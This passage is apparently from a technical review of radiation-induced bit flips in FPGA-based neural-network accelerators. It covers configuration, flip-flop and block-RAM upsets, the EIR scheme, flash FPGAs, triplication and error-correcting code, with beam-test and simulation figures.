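The system did worse in a harder test, in which the team let faults build up until something visibly went wrong. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of network, board and type of bit. In 71–76% of the runs, the system detected the problem, reloaded the accelerator and produced the right answer. In 19–22%, it produced a wrong result without detecting a problem. In the rest, the accelerator stopped responding or still had a fault after the reload. These later tests covered the whole accelerator, including control and output logic that the column checksum does not check, which probably explains much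 of the difference. The 94% figure should therefore not be taken as the detection rate for a complete accelerator.

### Emulated Integrity Replica

Many FPGA chips include an ordinary processor that has little to do while the accelerator is running. Malik and colleagues' Emulated Integrity Replica (EIR) uses this spare time to check and repair the accelerator without adding a second copy of it to the FPGA fabric.

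The processor regularly saves the contents of the accelerator's registers to external memory. A short program called Rabbit repeats selected calculations and compares the results with the accelerator's. If they differ, a second program called Tortoise simulates the accelerator gate by gate, starting from the last good save, to work out what the registers should now contain. The processor writes these values back, and the accelerator continues from there.

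EIR's fault model covers temporary flips of one or more bits caused by radiation, voltage fluctuations or electromagnetic interference, but not permanent faults. EIR does not check the block RAM, the processor or the external memory because it assumes that error-correcting code or something similar protects them. This is a large assumption, because most of the upsets in the ChipIr static test occurred in block RAM, and the DPU tested there did not use error correction on its block RAM.

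Malik and colleagues report that, in the fully connected layers of LeNet-5, EIR detects at least 95% of faults when it checks the most influential 30% of neurons. They warn that the 30% threshold may not suit other networks. They injected faults by changing bits in the saved copy of the circuit's registers just before the comparison, rather than by flipping bits in the running circuit, so the faults were visible to the checker by design. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often EIR would detect a real configuration upset.

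EIR also cannot fully recover from a configuration upset, because it rewrites the registers but leaves the LUT contents and routing as they are. If a flipped routing bit caused the error, it would soon recur in the restored accelerator. EIR therefore needs a scrubber alongside it to repair the circuit while EIR restores the data.

The comparison with duplication covers 11 circuits on a 28 nm Zynq-7000 chip, from a simple counter to parts of neural networks. Duplication, which detects errors but does not show which copy is correct, used 2 to 2.25 times as many LUTs and flip-flops as EIR. It also raised average power from about 2.8 to 5.5 watts. These figures cover only the FPGA fabric, so they exclude the extra work EIR gives the processor.

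The accelerator finishes a test layer of 4,096 multiply-accumulates in 44 microseconds, but the processor takes about 172 microseconds to check 30% of them. At the same speed, checking 5% of the 4 billion multiply-accumulates in ResNet-50, a much larger network, would take 28 seconds per image, so the processor could check only a tiny sample.

Malik and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds to calculate the correct register values after a fault and 5.7 milliseconds to write them back. The total of about 38 milliseconds is longer than the few milliseconds of downtime they describe. The accelerator would miss at least one image from a camera running at 30 images per second. Whether that is acceptable in a car depends on how quickly its safety design requires it to react to a fault.

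### Flash-based FPGAs

Flash-based FPGAs, such as Microchip's PolarFire family, largely avoid configuration upsets. A flash cell stores its bit as electric charge trapped inside an insulator, and this charge determines whether a transistor conducts. Unlike an SRAM cell, a flash cell has no loop of inverters for a short pulse to flip. A particle would have to remove a large part of the trapped charge to change the bit, which a single strike very rarely does.

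The circuit therefore stays as the designer built it, and the chip does not need a configuration scrubber. The chip also starts working as soon as it has power, because it doesn't have to load its configuration from another chip.

Flip-flops and block RAM in these chips use ordinary storage cells, so upsets can still flip bits in weights, activations and counters. Pulses in the logic and on clock wires can also still cause errors. Block-RAM upsets are easier to handle than configuration upsets, though, because error correction can repair most of them and none of them changes the circuit.

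On long missions, total ionising dose slowly drains the trapped charge in flash cells and can damage the high-voltage circuits that write to them. A chip with damaged write circuits may keep running its existing design but no longer accept a new one, so satellite operators may be unable to upload improved networks after launch.

Designers also give up capacity and flexibility. Flash-based FPGAs are generally smaller and slower than the largest SRAM-based ones, with fewer multipliers and less memory for weights. Users can reprogram them only a limited number of times, and generally cannot replace one part of the circuit while the rest keeps running. AMD's DPU is not available for them. Flash-based chips suit a small network that has to run for years without interruption. A network that needs thousands of multipliers will usually need an SRAM-based chip, with scrubbing and some way of catching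 the errors that scrubbing does not fix.

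## Upsets in flip-flops

Scrubbing and flash configuration cells protect the circuit, but not the values passing through it. Many of these values sit in flip-flops, often for a single clock cycle. An upset in a flip-flop leaves the circuit intact and usually disappears at the next write. But it can do lasting harm if the circuit uses the wrong value to calculate the next one.

### What flip-flops hold

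Flip-flops in an accelerator's pipeline hold operands on their way to a multiplier. At the DPU's clock speed of 325 MHz, a register that takes a new value every cycle keeps each one for about 3 nanoseconds, so an upset there corrupts one operand. Other registers hold their values longer, such as those that keep a weight beside its multiplier for thousands of cycles.

An accumulator holds a running total and can carry an error through many writes. Suppose the total is 40 and the bit worth 64 flips, giving 104. If the next product is 15, the new total is 119 instead of 55. Every later total is also 64 too high until the accumulator starts a new sum. Address counters carry errors forward in the same way.

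State machines control the order of operations and use their present state to choose the next state. Suppose two flip-flops encode four steps: 00 for idle, 01 for load, 10 for compute and 11 for write. An upset that changes 01 to 11 skips the computation, and the accelerator writes out old results. Another upset may leave the state machine waiting for a signal that has already passed, so the accelerator hangs until it is reset.

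Flip-flops also control the transfer of data between blocks. In AXI, the usual on-chip connection in AMD's designs, the sender sets a "valid" bit when it has a word to send, the receiver sets a "ready" bit, and the word moves on a clock edge when both are 1. An upset that wrongly sets "valid" can insert an extra word, so every later pixel arrives one place late. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) reports prolonged wrong output on AXI streams after simulated bit flips in the control modules of a convolution circuit.

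### Direct flips and captured pulses

A particle can flip a flip-flop directly by depositing charge inside it, much as in an SRAM cell. It can also hit the logic between two flip-flops and cause a brief voltage pulse, which becomes a stored error only if a flip-flop captures it. NASA's *FPGA Radiation Test Guidelines 2012* (2012) assigns separate probabilities to a gate generating a pulse, the pulse staying strong enough to reach a flip-flop, and the logic on the way not blocking it. For example, an AND gate blocks a pulse on one input when its other input is 0.

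The pulse also has to arrive at a clock edge. For a pulse shorter than the clock period, the chance is roughly:

chance of capture ≈ pulse width × clock frequency

A flip-flop has a 1% chance of capturing a 100-picosecond pulse at 100 MHz, about 3% at 325 MHz, and 6.5% at 650 MHz, the clock speed of the DPU's DSP blocks. Errors from captured pulses therefore increase roughly in proportion to clock speed.

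Particles cause direct flips at about the same rate at any clock speed, but a faster clock can keep more of them from spreading. A flip spreads only if the wrong value travels through the logic to the next flip-flop before the clock edge. If this takes 2 nanoseconds, flips in the first 80% of a 10-nanosecond cycle arrive in time, but only those in the first 35% of a 3.1-nanosecond cycle do. A faster clock doesn't help a register that holds its value over many cycles.

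Pulses on shared clock and reset wires are more serious because they can change many flip-flops at once, and some resets act without waiting for a clock edge. *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption* (Darvishi, 2026) explains that a configuration upset can also cause a flip-flop to capture a wrong value by slowing its input wire. Unlike a pulse, this fault lasts until the configuration is repaired.

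### Measured sensitivity

Two teams tested flip-flops in AMD's 16 nm UltraScale+ family with heavy ions. Lee and colleagues stopped the clock, which excludes most upsets from captured pulses, and compared the flip-flops' contents before and after irradiation. In *Single-Event Characterization of Xilinx UltraScale+ MPSOC*, Glorieux, Evans and colleagues kept data moving through chains of flip-flops while a scrubber repaired the configuration. The table gives the value of each team's fitted curve at an LET of 10 MeV·cm²/mg.

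| Memory | Lee and colleagues (cm² per bit) | Glorieux and colleagues (cm² per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration memory | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Block RAM | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Flip-flops | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The results for configuration memory and block RAM agree to within a factor of about two, but the flip-flop results differ by a factor of 18. Pulses on reset wires may explain much of the gap. Lee and colleagues set up their resets so that any such pulse would flip the stored value, and they warn that their count may include these flips. Glorieux and colleagues designed their test to filter out bursts of errors. Both teams still found flip-flops more sensitive than configuration bits. Vlagkoulis, Agiakatsikas and colleagues, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Xilinx Zynq-7000 APSoCs in Space Radiation Environments*, found the same for protons in an older 28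 nm chip.

Flip-flops are far less numerous than the other two kinds of memory, however:

| | Whole XCZU9EG | DPU design |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration bits | 143.0 million | 59.3 million (essential bits) |
| Block-RAM bits | 33.6 million | 19.2 million (in the blocks used) |
| Flip-flops | 548,160 | 203,901 |

The flip-flop counts leave out registers inside the DSP blocks. Each block has a 48-bit register for its result, so the DPU's 1,395 blocks hold about 67,000 more bits in these registers, not counting the input registers.

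*Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough estimate of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per flip-flop per day in geosynchronous orbit, based on measurements of a 28 nm flip-flop. At that rate, a circuit with 203,901 flip-flops would have one upset about every 17 days.

### Shift registers built from LUTs

Some LUTs can work as shift registers, in which every bit moves one place on each clock edge. One LUT can delay a signal by up to 32 cycles and so replace 32 flip-flops. The bits are stored in the LUT's memory cells, but a scrubber has to skip them because they change in normal operation. If the register shifts on every cycle, a wrong bit leaves it within 32 cycles, which is about 0.1 microseconds at 325 MHz.

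Agiakatsikas and colleagues tested these registers with neutrons at ChipIr and published a cross-section of 1.32 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit. This figure implies that they counted 64 bits in each of the XCZU9EG's 144,000 suitable LUTs. But each register held only 32 bits of data, because it uses two cells to store each bit. The cross-section per bit of data is therefore about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm², or 14 times that of a configuration bit in the same test.

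The figure excludes the pulse that corrupted 256 bits in one slice. The slice contained eight 32-bit shift registers on one clock signal, so a pulse on that signal affected them all. If such a pulse acts as an extra clock edge, every bit moves one place too far. In an accelerator, up to 32 values would then emerge a cycle early and be paired with the wrong weights. One event at this fluence corresponds to about 0.1 FIT in New York, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

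The ChipIr results include no separate figure for flip-flops, and AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* covers only configuration memory, block RAM and UltraRAM. The nearest substitute is the figure for shift registers. If flip-flops were as sensitive to neutrons as the shift registers, the DPU's 203,901 flip-flops would have a combined upset rate of about 7 FIT in New York. The DPU's essential configuration bits would have a rate of about 142 FIT at the cross-section from the same test, roughly half the 296 FIT calculated from AMD's rate. Even if flip-flops were ten times as sensitive as the shift registers, upsets in the essential bits would be about twice as common as upsets in flip-flops.

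### How errors spread through a systolic array

Many accelerators use a systolic array like Cora and colleagues', which is a grid of multiplying units. Weights stay in place while inputs move across the rows and partial sums move down the columns.

Suppose the first row of a three-column array holds the weights 2, −1 and 4, and receives the inputs 5, 0 and 3 in turn. The effect of flipping a bit worth 16 depends on the register:

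| Register hit | What changes | Errors in the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Input, first column | 5 becomes 21 | 32, −16 and 64, one in each column |
| Weight, first column | 2 becomes 18 | 80, 0 and 48 in successive sums of the first column |
| Partial sum, first column | One total rises by 16 | 16 in one sum |

A wrong input passes through its row once and affects each column it reaches. A wrong weight affects only one column, but it stays until the accelerator loads a new one. A wrong partial sum affects only one result, but partial sums usually have 32 bits, so a flip in a high bit can cause a much larger error than any flip in an eight-bit input or weight.

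Vacca, Azimi and Sterpone (2023), in *Analyzing the SEU-induced Error Propagation in Systolic Array on SRAM-based FPGA*, traced similar paths in an array on a 28 nm Zynq chip. They injected faults into configuration bits. These faults could break a wire and corrupt every value it carried, whereas an error from a register upset would follow the same path only while the wrong value remained.

Other arrays keep the partial sums in place and move both inputs and weights. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues simulated an 8-by-8 array of this kind in *ENFOR-SA* (2026). Weights moved from left to right, so a flip in one of the first columns reached more units and was more likely to change the layer's output.

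They also flipped two control bits in each unit. If the "valid" bit wrongly becomes 0, the unit skips one multiply-accumulate. If the "propagate" bit wrongly becomes 1, the unit replaces its total with the total from the unit above. This bit then travels down the column and causes the same fault in every unit below, so the upper rows are the most critical. The two control flip-flops in an upper unit may therefore need protection more than many of its data flip-flops.

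### Which registers and bits matter most

Most register-level results come from simulations of non-FPGA circuits. These simulations usually model a circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them, so researchers can flip any bit in any cycle. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018), an early example, injects faults into input, weight and intermediate registers. The method is slow. *Thales* (2022) reports that testing every flip-flop in every cycle of one small convolutional layer takes 216,000 processor-hours.

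In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025), Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues simulated an array with eight-bit inputs and weights and 32-bit sums. In each run they flipped one random flip-flop in one random cycle, then compared the network's answer with its answer in a fault-free run. The accumulators that collect the array's results were the most vulnerable registers, followed by the 32-bit registers inside the array.

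| Network and images | Accuracy without faults | Flips that changed the class, in the worst register type |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Flips in the eight-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. In the smallest array, almost 18% of flips in the pooling registers changed LeNet's output scores for digits, but hardly any changed the predicted digit. The team says flips in accumulators are worse because accumulators have a larger range and hold a sum for many cycles.

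The effect of a flip depends on which bit of the sum it hits. Suppose the circuit divides each 32-bit sum by 256, rounds it and limits it to between −128 and 127. Rounding removes the effect of most flips in the lowest eight bits. A flip in one of the next seven bits changes the result by 1 to 64, and a flip in one of the top 17 can push it to its limit. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, many of these large errors disappear too. In a negative sum, the unused high bits are all 1s, so flipping one below the sign bit makes the sum more negative and the output is still zero. Flipping the sign bit changes the output to 127.

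Jonckers and colleagues attribute the poor result on photographs to the network's lower accuracy, which leaves a smaller margin between the right class and the others. This explanation is plausible, but the images and the accuracy changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Their 2024 simulation, which used random data instead of trained networks, seems to show the opposite. Flips in the registers after the accumulator were the most likely to reach the output, and flips in the 32-bit registers were much less likely to do so. But random data kept every part of the pipeline busy, whereas in a real network the later stages often wait for the array. The 32-bit registers also caused the largest errors and contained the most flip-flops, so both studies support protecting them first. The distribution of flip-flops varies with the design. In the 32-by-32 array in *Thales*, inputs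 and weights account for 61% of flip-flops, outputs for 22% and control for 17%.

Larger networks tolerate more upsets, at least when the results are averaged over many registers. Tonetto and colleagues found that 0.11% to 1.00% of flips changed the predicted class across ten image networks. When they changed values in software without simulating the array, the average rate was more than five times as high, because software injection does not account for faults that the hardware masks.

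In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning a network makes it more vulnerable to bit flips. They cut two networks to 20% of their original channels and simulated flips in a processing element's inputs, weights, biases, sums and outputs. The smaller networks were more sensitive to each flip, but they needed less than a fifth of the calculations, so a particle had less time to hit a register in use. For ResNet-18, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and for MobileNetV2 the estimated failure rate fell slightly.

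This trade-off works for flip-flops because the accelerator overwrites most upsets that occur between images before it uses the registers again. It doesn't work for configuration upsets, which last through the idle time. On a shared engine such as the DPU, pruning leaves the circuit unchanged, so it could increase the number of wrong answers from configuration upsets.

### Testing every flip-flop in a binarised network

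Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, compared upsets in flip-flops with upsets in configuration memory in one FPGA design. They used FINN to build a network with one-bit weights and activations that recognises handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. The network uses 6,811 LUTs, 6,462 flip-flops and eight block RAMs.

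For configuration memory, they injected 194,031 faults, one at a time, into a real UltraScale+ chip. This was a tenth of the design's 1.94 million essential bits, and each fault lasted for a whole classification. For flip-flops, they used a simulator and flipped each one in every one of a classification's 235 clock cycles, which took about 1.5 million injections.

| Result | Essential configuration bits | Flip-flops |
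|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, same digit | 4.98% | 2.69% |
| Crash | 1.06% | 2.25% |
| Wrong digit | 0.23% | 0.12% |

A flip-flop upset was about half as likely as a configuration upset to change the digit, but twice as likely to cause a crash. The per-layer results suggest that upsets in control logic caused many of the crashes. The third hidden layer was active for only 16 of the 235 cycles, yet 3.06% of upsets in its flip-flops crashed the network. Some of these upsets occurred before the layer became active, so they must have remained in its control circuits until then.

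Flips in one 32-bit register caused most of the wrong digits. The register forms the memory addresses from which the first layer reads its weights, so a flip makes the layer use the wrong weights. Excluding this register would lower the share of first-layer flips that changed the digit from 0.45% to 0.04%. This implies that about a fifth of the flips in the register gave a wrong digit.

The percentages do not account for the number of bits of each type. Multiplying them by the bit counts gives about 122,000 essential configuration bits whose upset would affect the output or cause a crash, but the equivalent of only 327 flip-flops. Even if each flip-flop were 14 times as sensitive to neutrons as a configuration bit, flip-flops would cause only about 4% of these failures and 9% of the crashes. Without scrubbing, their share would be lower, because configuration faults would persist into later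 images.

The network is too small for its failure rates to apply to a large accelerator. Its one-bit activations limit the damage a single flip can do, whereas the 32-bit sums in an eight-bit design allow much larger errors. The flip-flop test covered only one classification run, and an image that was harder to classify might have given more wrong digits. The runs did not overlap, so the test could not show an upset spreading from one image to the next, as it might in a busy pipeline.

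The team also repeated the flip-flop test with random samples. A sample with a 1% margin of error gave totals similar to the full test's, but one with a 5% margin found no wrong digits. A small injection campaign can therefore miss the rare faults that produce wrong digits.

### Protecting flip-flops

Chipmakers can build hardened flip-flops, which store each bit on several linked nodes so that a strike on one node doesn't flip the cell. These cells take up roughly twice the area and are usually slower. FPGA users cannot add them to an existing chip, so they have to choose a model that has them. Hardened cells can still capture a pulse from the surrounding logic.

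Users can instead apply local TMR, which triplicates the flip-flops but not the logic that feeds them. A voter corrects a direct flip in one copy. In an accumulator, the corrected value must feed the next addition, or the error stays in that copy. Local TMR fails when a pulse in the shared logic reaches all three copies at the same clock edge. Preventing this requires triplicating the logic too.

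Glorieux and colleagues tested a triplicated chain of flip-flops with three voters at each stage and the copies in separate slices. They saw no upsets, but the chain was short, so the result shows only that the upset rate was at least two to four times lower than in ordinary flip-flops. Bursts of errors still occurred, possibly from configuration upsets.

Triplicating every flip-flop in the DPU would take 611,703 flip-flops, 12% more than the XCZU9EG has. With one voter LUT for each original flip-flop, the design would also need 14% more LUTs than the chip has. The voters would slow the circuit too, and Agiakatsikas and colleagues already had to change the design tool's default settings to reach 325 MHz.

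Protecting only a few registers takes much less logic. For the weight-address register in the binarised network, local TMR would need 64 more flip-flops and at least 32 more LUTs, or about 1% and 0.5% of the design's totals. Accumulators are harder to protect because many of them sit inside DSP blocks, and triplicating a register there requires three blocks. A range check needs fewer resources. A sum of 1,000 eight-bit products fits in 25 bits, so the top eight bits of a 32-bit accumulator should all be the same. A few LUTs can detect a mismatch and trigger a recalculation.

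State machines need a different approach because a flip can produce another valid state. If four states are encoded in two flip-flops, every flip does this. With one flip-flop per state, exactly one of the four should be 1, so any single flip produces an invalid pattern. A safe state machine detects this and returns to a known state. With five flip-flops, the four patterns can differ from each other in at least three places, which lets the circuit correct a single flip and continue. Designers have to tell the design tool to keep this recovery logic, because the tool may otherwise remove it as unreachable. A machine that returns to idle also abandons its current image, so the processor needs a timeout to detect the missing result and send the image again.

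## Upsets in block RAM

Block RAM holds most of the data on an accelerator's chip. An upset there corrupts a stored value but leaves the circuit that uses it intact. Error-correcting code can repair most of these errors, but designers have to enable it.

### What block RAM holds and for how long

An upset in a weight stored in block RAM corrupts only the products that use that weight, whereas a configuration upset that breaks a multiplier corrupts every product that multiplier computes. A configuration scrubber doesn't repair the weight because it skips the contents of block RAM, which change in normal operation. Something else has to write the correct value back.

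The time this takes depends on what the memory holds:

| Stored item | When the error disappears | What it can affect until then |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | When a later layer or image overwrites it | Part of one image |
| Weight on a shared engine | When other weights replace it in the buffer | Usually part of one image |
| Weight in a pipeline | When the system reloads the weights | Every image |
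| Instruction or control setting | When the system loads it again | A whole layer, or the accelerator stops |

The DPU that Agiakatsikas and colleagues tested buffers weights, biases and intermediate results in 257 block RAMs, which hold about 1.2 megabytes in total. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, too many to fit, so the DPU fetches them from external memory for every image, and each fetch replaces any flipped weight in the buffer. A small network in a FINN pipeline can keep all its weights on the chip. A flipped weight there is as persistent as a configuration upset and stays wrong until the system reloads it.

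Errors in weights and activations also spread differently within an image. Suppose a convolutional layer has 3-by-3 filters and 64 output channels of 56 by 56 pixels. A wrong weight can affect all 3,136 sums in one channel, while a wrong activation can affect nine sums in each of the 64 channels, or 576 in total. An upset in an activation has no effect if it occurs after the layer has read that activation for the last time.

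### How much one bit can change a value

Eight-bit weights usually use two's-complement format, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is therefore stored as 00000101. The table shows how an upset changes this weight and its product with an activation of 20, which should be 100.

| Flipped bit | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 (lowest) | 4 | 80 |
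| Worth 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Worth 64 | 69 | 1,380 |
| Worth −128 (sign) | −123 | −2,460 |

Flipping the lowest bit of the weight changes the product by 20, and flipping the sign bit changes it by 2,560. No single bit flip can change the product by more than that, because it can change an eight-bit weight by at most 128.

A 32-bit floating-point number has no such limit. Its eight exponent bits store a number E, and the value is scaled by 2 to the power E − 127. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the lowest exponent bit makes E 127 and doubles the value to 1. Flipping the top one makes E 254:

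2^(254 − 127) = 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸

Trained floating-point weights are nearly always between −2 and 2, and every number in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. An upset that flips this bit makes the weight enormous, or turns it into infinity or an invalid number, and the resulting product dominates the sum. These errors are easy to detect because a circuit can reject any weight outside the expected range. A range check works less well for eight-bit integers, since a corrupted value such as −123 may be a normal weight elsewhere in the same layer.

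### Flipping every weight bit in a small network

In *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured how often such changes matter. They ran LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, on a flash-based PolarFire FPGA in three versions with different precision. Over three months they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and classified 100 images after each flip. The last two columns come from adding up their counts for each layer and bit.

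| Weights | Accuracy | Weight memory | Wrong classifications per million tests | Share from the top two bits of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.5% | 61 KB | 8 | 70% |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 95.4% | 31 KB | 453 | 75% |
| 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit | 90.3% | 36 KB | 718 | 78% |

In the eight-bit version, upsets in the top two bits of each weight caused 70% of the wrong classifications, although those bits take up only a quarter of the memory. Their share of the errors was larger in the four-bit and two-bit versions, but this is less informative because they make up half of a four-bit weight and all of a two-bit one.

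Each flip caused about 55 times as many wrong classifications in the second version as in the first. (The paper's text gives a figure of several hundred times, which its counts do not support.) The second version has half as many bits for particles to hit, so the same exposure would cause about 27 times as many wrong classifications. Lower precision is not the whole explanation, because the first layer has eight-bit weights in both versions, yet flips there caused 7 wrong classifications in the first version and 591 in the second. The second version, which was less accurate, probably had a smaller margin between the right digit and the next most likely one, or its four-bit layers handled errors from the first layer badly.

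Cheng and colleagues also estimated how long each weight stays in the accelerator's buffer. A convolutional weight stays while the filter moves across the image, which by their formula takes up to 1.17 milliseconds in the first layer. A weight in a fully connected layer is used once and stays for about 90 nanoseconds. The 1.17-millisecond figure must be too high, because the whole layer took only 0.30 milliseconds to run, but convolutional weights do stay much longer. In their estimate for the eight-bit version, the fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights but account for only about 0.01% of the failures.

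That result applies only to accelerators that stream their weights. If all the weights stayed in block RAM, they would be exposed for the same length of time, and the fully connected layers would account for about 26% of the wrong classifications. The choice of accelerator therefore affects which layers are worth protecting.

### Instructions and control settings

Cheng and colleagues found control settings far more sensitive to bit flips than weights. Their accelerator keeps settings such as addresses, image sizes and filter sizes in a small memory of 79 words. When they flipped each bit of 15 important words, on average about half of the tests gave a wrong classification and about 40% kept the accelerator from finishing. Any flip in the words that start a calculation or report its completion stopped the accelerator. Flips in the address of the weights never stopped it, but 70% of them gave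 a wrong classification because the accelerator read the wrong part of memory.

They then put the whole system, including the small RISC-V processor that controls the accelerator, in a neutron beam at Tohoku University. The processor has 64 KB of memory for instructions and 64 KB for data. Across three flash-based boards without protection, the processor crashed 56 times, while the accelerator failed or misclassified 15 times. Resetting the system after each round of images reduced the processor's crash rate by 82%, because upsets no longer accumulated in its memory. After the team triplicated that memory, they saw no crashes at a similar fluence.

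In the whole campaign, they traced only two misclassifications to flipped weights or activations. They conclude that designers can ignore such upsets unless the application is extremely safety-critical. This advice is reasonable for a small, accurate network that reloads its weights for every image, but poor for a pipeline with permanent weights, and a driver-assistance camera is safety-critical anyway. The more widely useful lesson is that a few thousand bits of instructions and settings may need protection more than millions of bits of weights.

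### How error-correcting code works

Error-correcting code adds check bits to each word. Take a word with four data bits, 0101, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and each one makes the number of 1s in its group even:

| Check bit | Data positions in its group | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 0 |

If a particle flips position 6, check bits 2 and 4 no longer match their groups, but check bit 1 still does. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the error (2 + 4 = 6), and the decoder inverts that bit.

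One more check bit covers the whole word and lets the decoder tell single errors from double ones. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd. Two flips leave it even but still cause the parity check to fail in at least one group, so the decoder reports an error it cannot repair. Three flips make the total odd again, so the decoder usually treats them as a single error and may change a fourth bit.

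Seven group checks and one overall check are enough for 64 data bits. AMD's chips use this arrangement in block RAM and UltraRAM. Xilinx's *UltraScale Architecture Memory Resources* (2020) describes how the memory generates the eight check bits at each write and tests them at each read. The 7 nm Versal family also uses eight check bits for 64 data bits, according to AMD's *Creating 8 Parity Bits for a 64-bit Word* (2026).

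During a read, the decoder corrects the copy it sends to the accelerator but leaves the flipped bit in memory. If a second particle later flips another bit in the same word, the error becomes uncorrectable. A designer can prevent this by adding logic that writes the corrected word back, which is easier because the memory outputs the address it has just read. Microsemi's *Error Detection and Correction on RTG4 LSRAM Memory* shows such a circuit for a flash-based FPGA. The circuit rewrites the word when the memory signals a corrected error.

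A beam test can make a design without write-back look worse than it would be in a car. With ECC on every block RAM, the XCZU9EG has 466,944 words of 72 bits. At AMD's rate of 15 FIT per megabit, the chance that two separate upsets hit the same word within 10,000 hours without a reload is about 3 in 100 billion at sea level. At 40,000 feet it is about 7 in a million. In the ChipIr beam, it would happen about every 50 minutes, even with a reload every 23 minutes.

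Double errors are more likely to come from a single particle that flips several neighbouring cells than from two separate upsets. Interleaving places neighbouring cells in different words, much as it places neighbouring configuration bits in different frames, so ECC can correct each flip separately. Without ECC, interleaving does not help, because three flips would corrupt three words instead of one.

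### The cost of ECC

An error-correcting code (ECC) with eight check bits for every 64 data bits adds 12.5% to the storage. A 36-kilobit block RAM already has room for the check bits, but a designer who doesn't use ECC can store data in that space.

The restrictions on width and access are often a bigger problem. According to Xilinx, ECC in block RAM requires a width of 72 bits for both reading and writing, and one port can then only write while the other can only read. An accelerator that needs two reads per cycle from the same memory cannot use this ECC. Intel's *AN 307* (2023) describes a similar restriction on the main type of memory block in Intel's FPGAs.

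The fixed width makes small weights harder to read and update. A block RAM without ECC can store one eight-bit weight at each of 4,096 addresses, but with ECC it stores eight weights at each of 512 addresses, so extra logic must select the right one. To change a single weight or activation, the circuit must read all eight, replace one and write them all back so that the memory can calculate new check bits.

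Decoding also takes time. Designers can add a register between the memory and the decoder to allow a faster clock, but each read then takes one more cycle. A pipeline that reads weights in a known order can request them a cycle earlier, but a circuit that needs each result to determine the next address has to wait the extra cycle.

UltraRAM avoids some of these restrictions. It is always 72 bits wide, and each of its two ports has its own encoder and decoder, so both can read and write with ECC, though partial writes are still not allowed. UltraRAM starts up filled with zeros, so a design that keeps its weights there must already have a way to load them and can replace damaged ones the same way.

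If the built-in code does not suit a design, engineers can build one from ordinary logic. AMD's *Creating Eight Parity Bits for a 64-bit Word* (2025) warns that calculating the check bits this way takes many XOR circuits. The ready-made version in Efinix's *AN 072* adds two or three clock cycles to each read and each write. On an SRAM-based FPGA, configuration upsets can also corrupt this extra logic.

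### Why designs leave ECC off

ECC is off by default, both in the memory blocks and in AMD's current tool for generating memories. The tool requires data widths in multiples of 64 bits when ECC is fully enabled, so a designer who starts with narrow memories may have to rearrange the accelerator's data flow to use ECC.

Many designers also rely on the network's tolerance of small errors. The DPU at ChipIr ran without ECC on its block RAM, and most of its wrong outputs left the predicted class unchanged. But the block RAMs in that design contain about 19.2 million bits, which at AMD's rate would have roughly 290 FIT of upsets in New York, about the same as the 296 FIT in its essential configuration bits. Without ECC, the design is therefore unprotected against about half of the upsets that could matter.

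Detecting an error in a weight can be enough, because external memory usually holds a correct copy. A block RAM can be configured nine bits wide, with room for one parity bit beside each eight-bit weight. If the parity is wrong, the accelerator reloads the weight. Parity checking works with narrow memories and needs only a few LUTs per port. However, it misses double errors and does not help with activations, which have no second copy.

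Cheng and colleagues propose another option for weights of four bits or fewer. The accelerator would store three copies of the top two bits of each four-bit weight, or of the top bit of each two-bit weight, and take a majority vote. They did not test this scheme in the beam, but by their count it would remove 73% to 75% of the wrong classifications caused by weight upsets in the two lower-precision versions of LeNet-5. It would also double the storage for those weights and halve the rate at which the accelerator can read them. ECC would correct any single flip for 12.5% more storage, so the voting scheme makes sense only where the 72-bit width is impractical.

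### Functional interrupts in block RAM

ECC is designed for errors that are few and scattered. The functional interrupt at ChipIr caused many errors in a single block RAM by filling it with alternating copies of its last two words. About 10.5 of the 36 kilobits changed, and the rest happened to match the new values already.

ECC would probably not have detected this. Each word in the test was 36 bits wide, so two of them make up one 72-bit ECC word, and the interrupt in effect copied the last 72-bit word over the whole memory. With ECC on, each copy would have included correct check bits. The decoder would have detected no error, and the accelerator would have used the same eight weights throughout the memory.

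ECC can detect other interrupts but cannot correct the errors they cause. *Identifying Radiation Induced Micro SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* reports an event in an Artix-7 chip that flipped the same two bits in all 512 words of a block RAM. ECC would have marked every word as uncorrectable. A similar event flipped 1,025 bits, leaving three errors in one word. The decoder would have treated them as a single error and made the word worse. The largest event, in a Kintex UltraScale chip, changed 5,311 bits.

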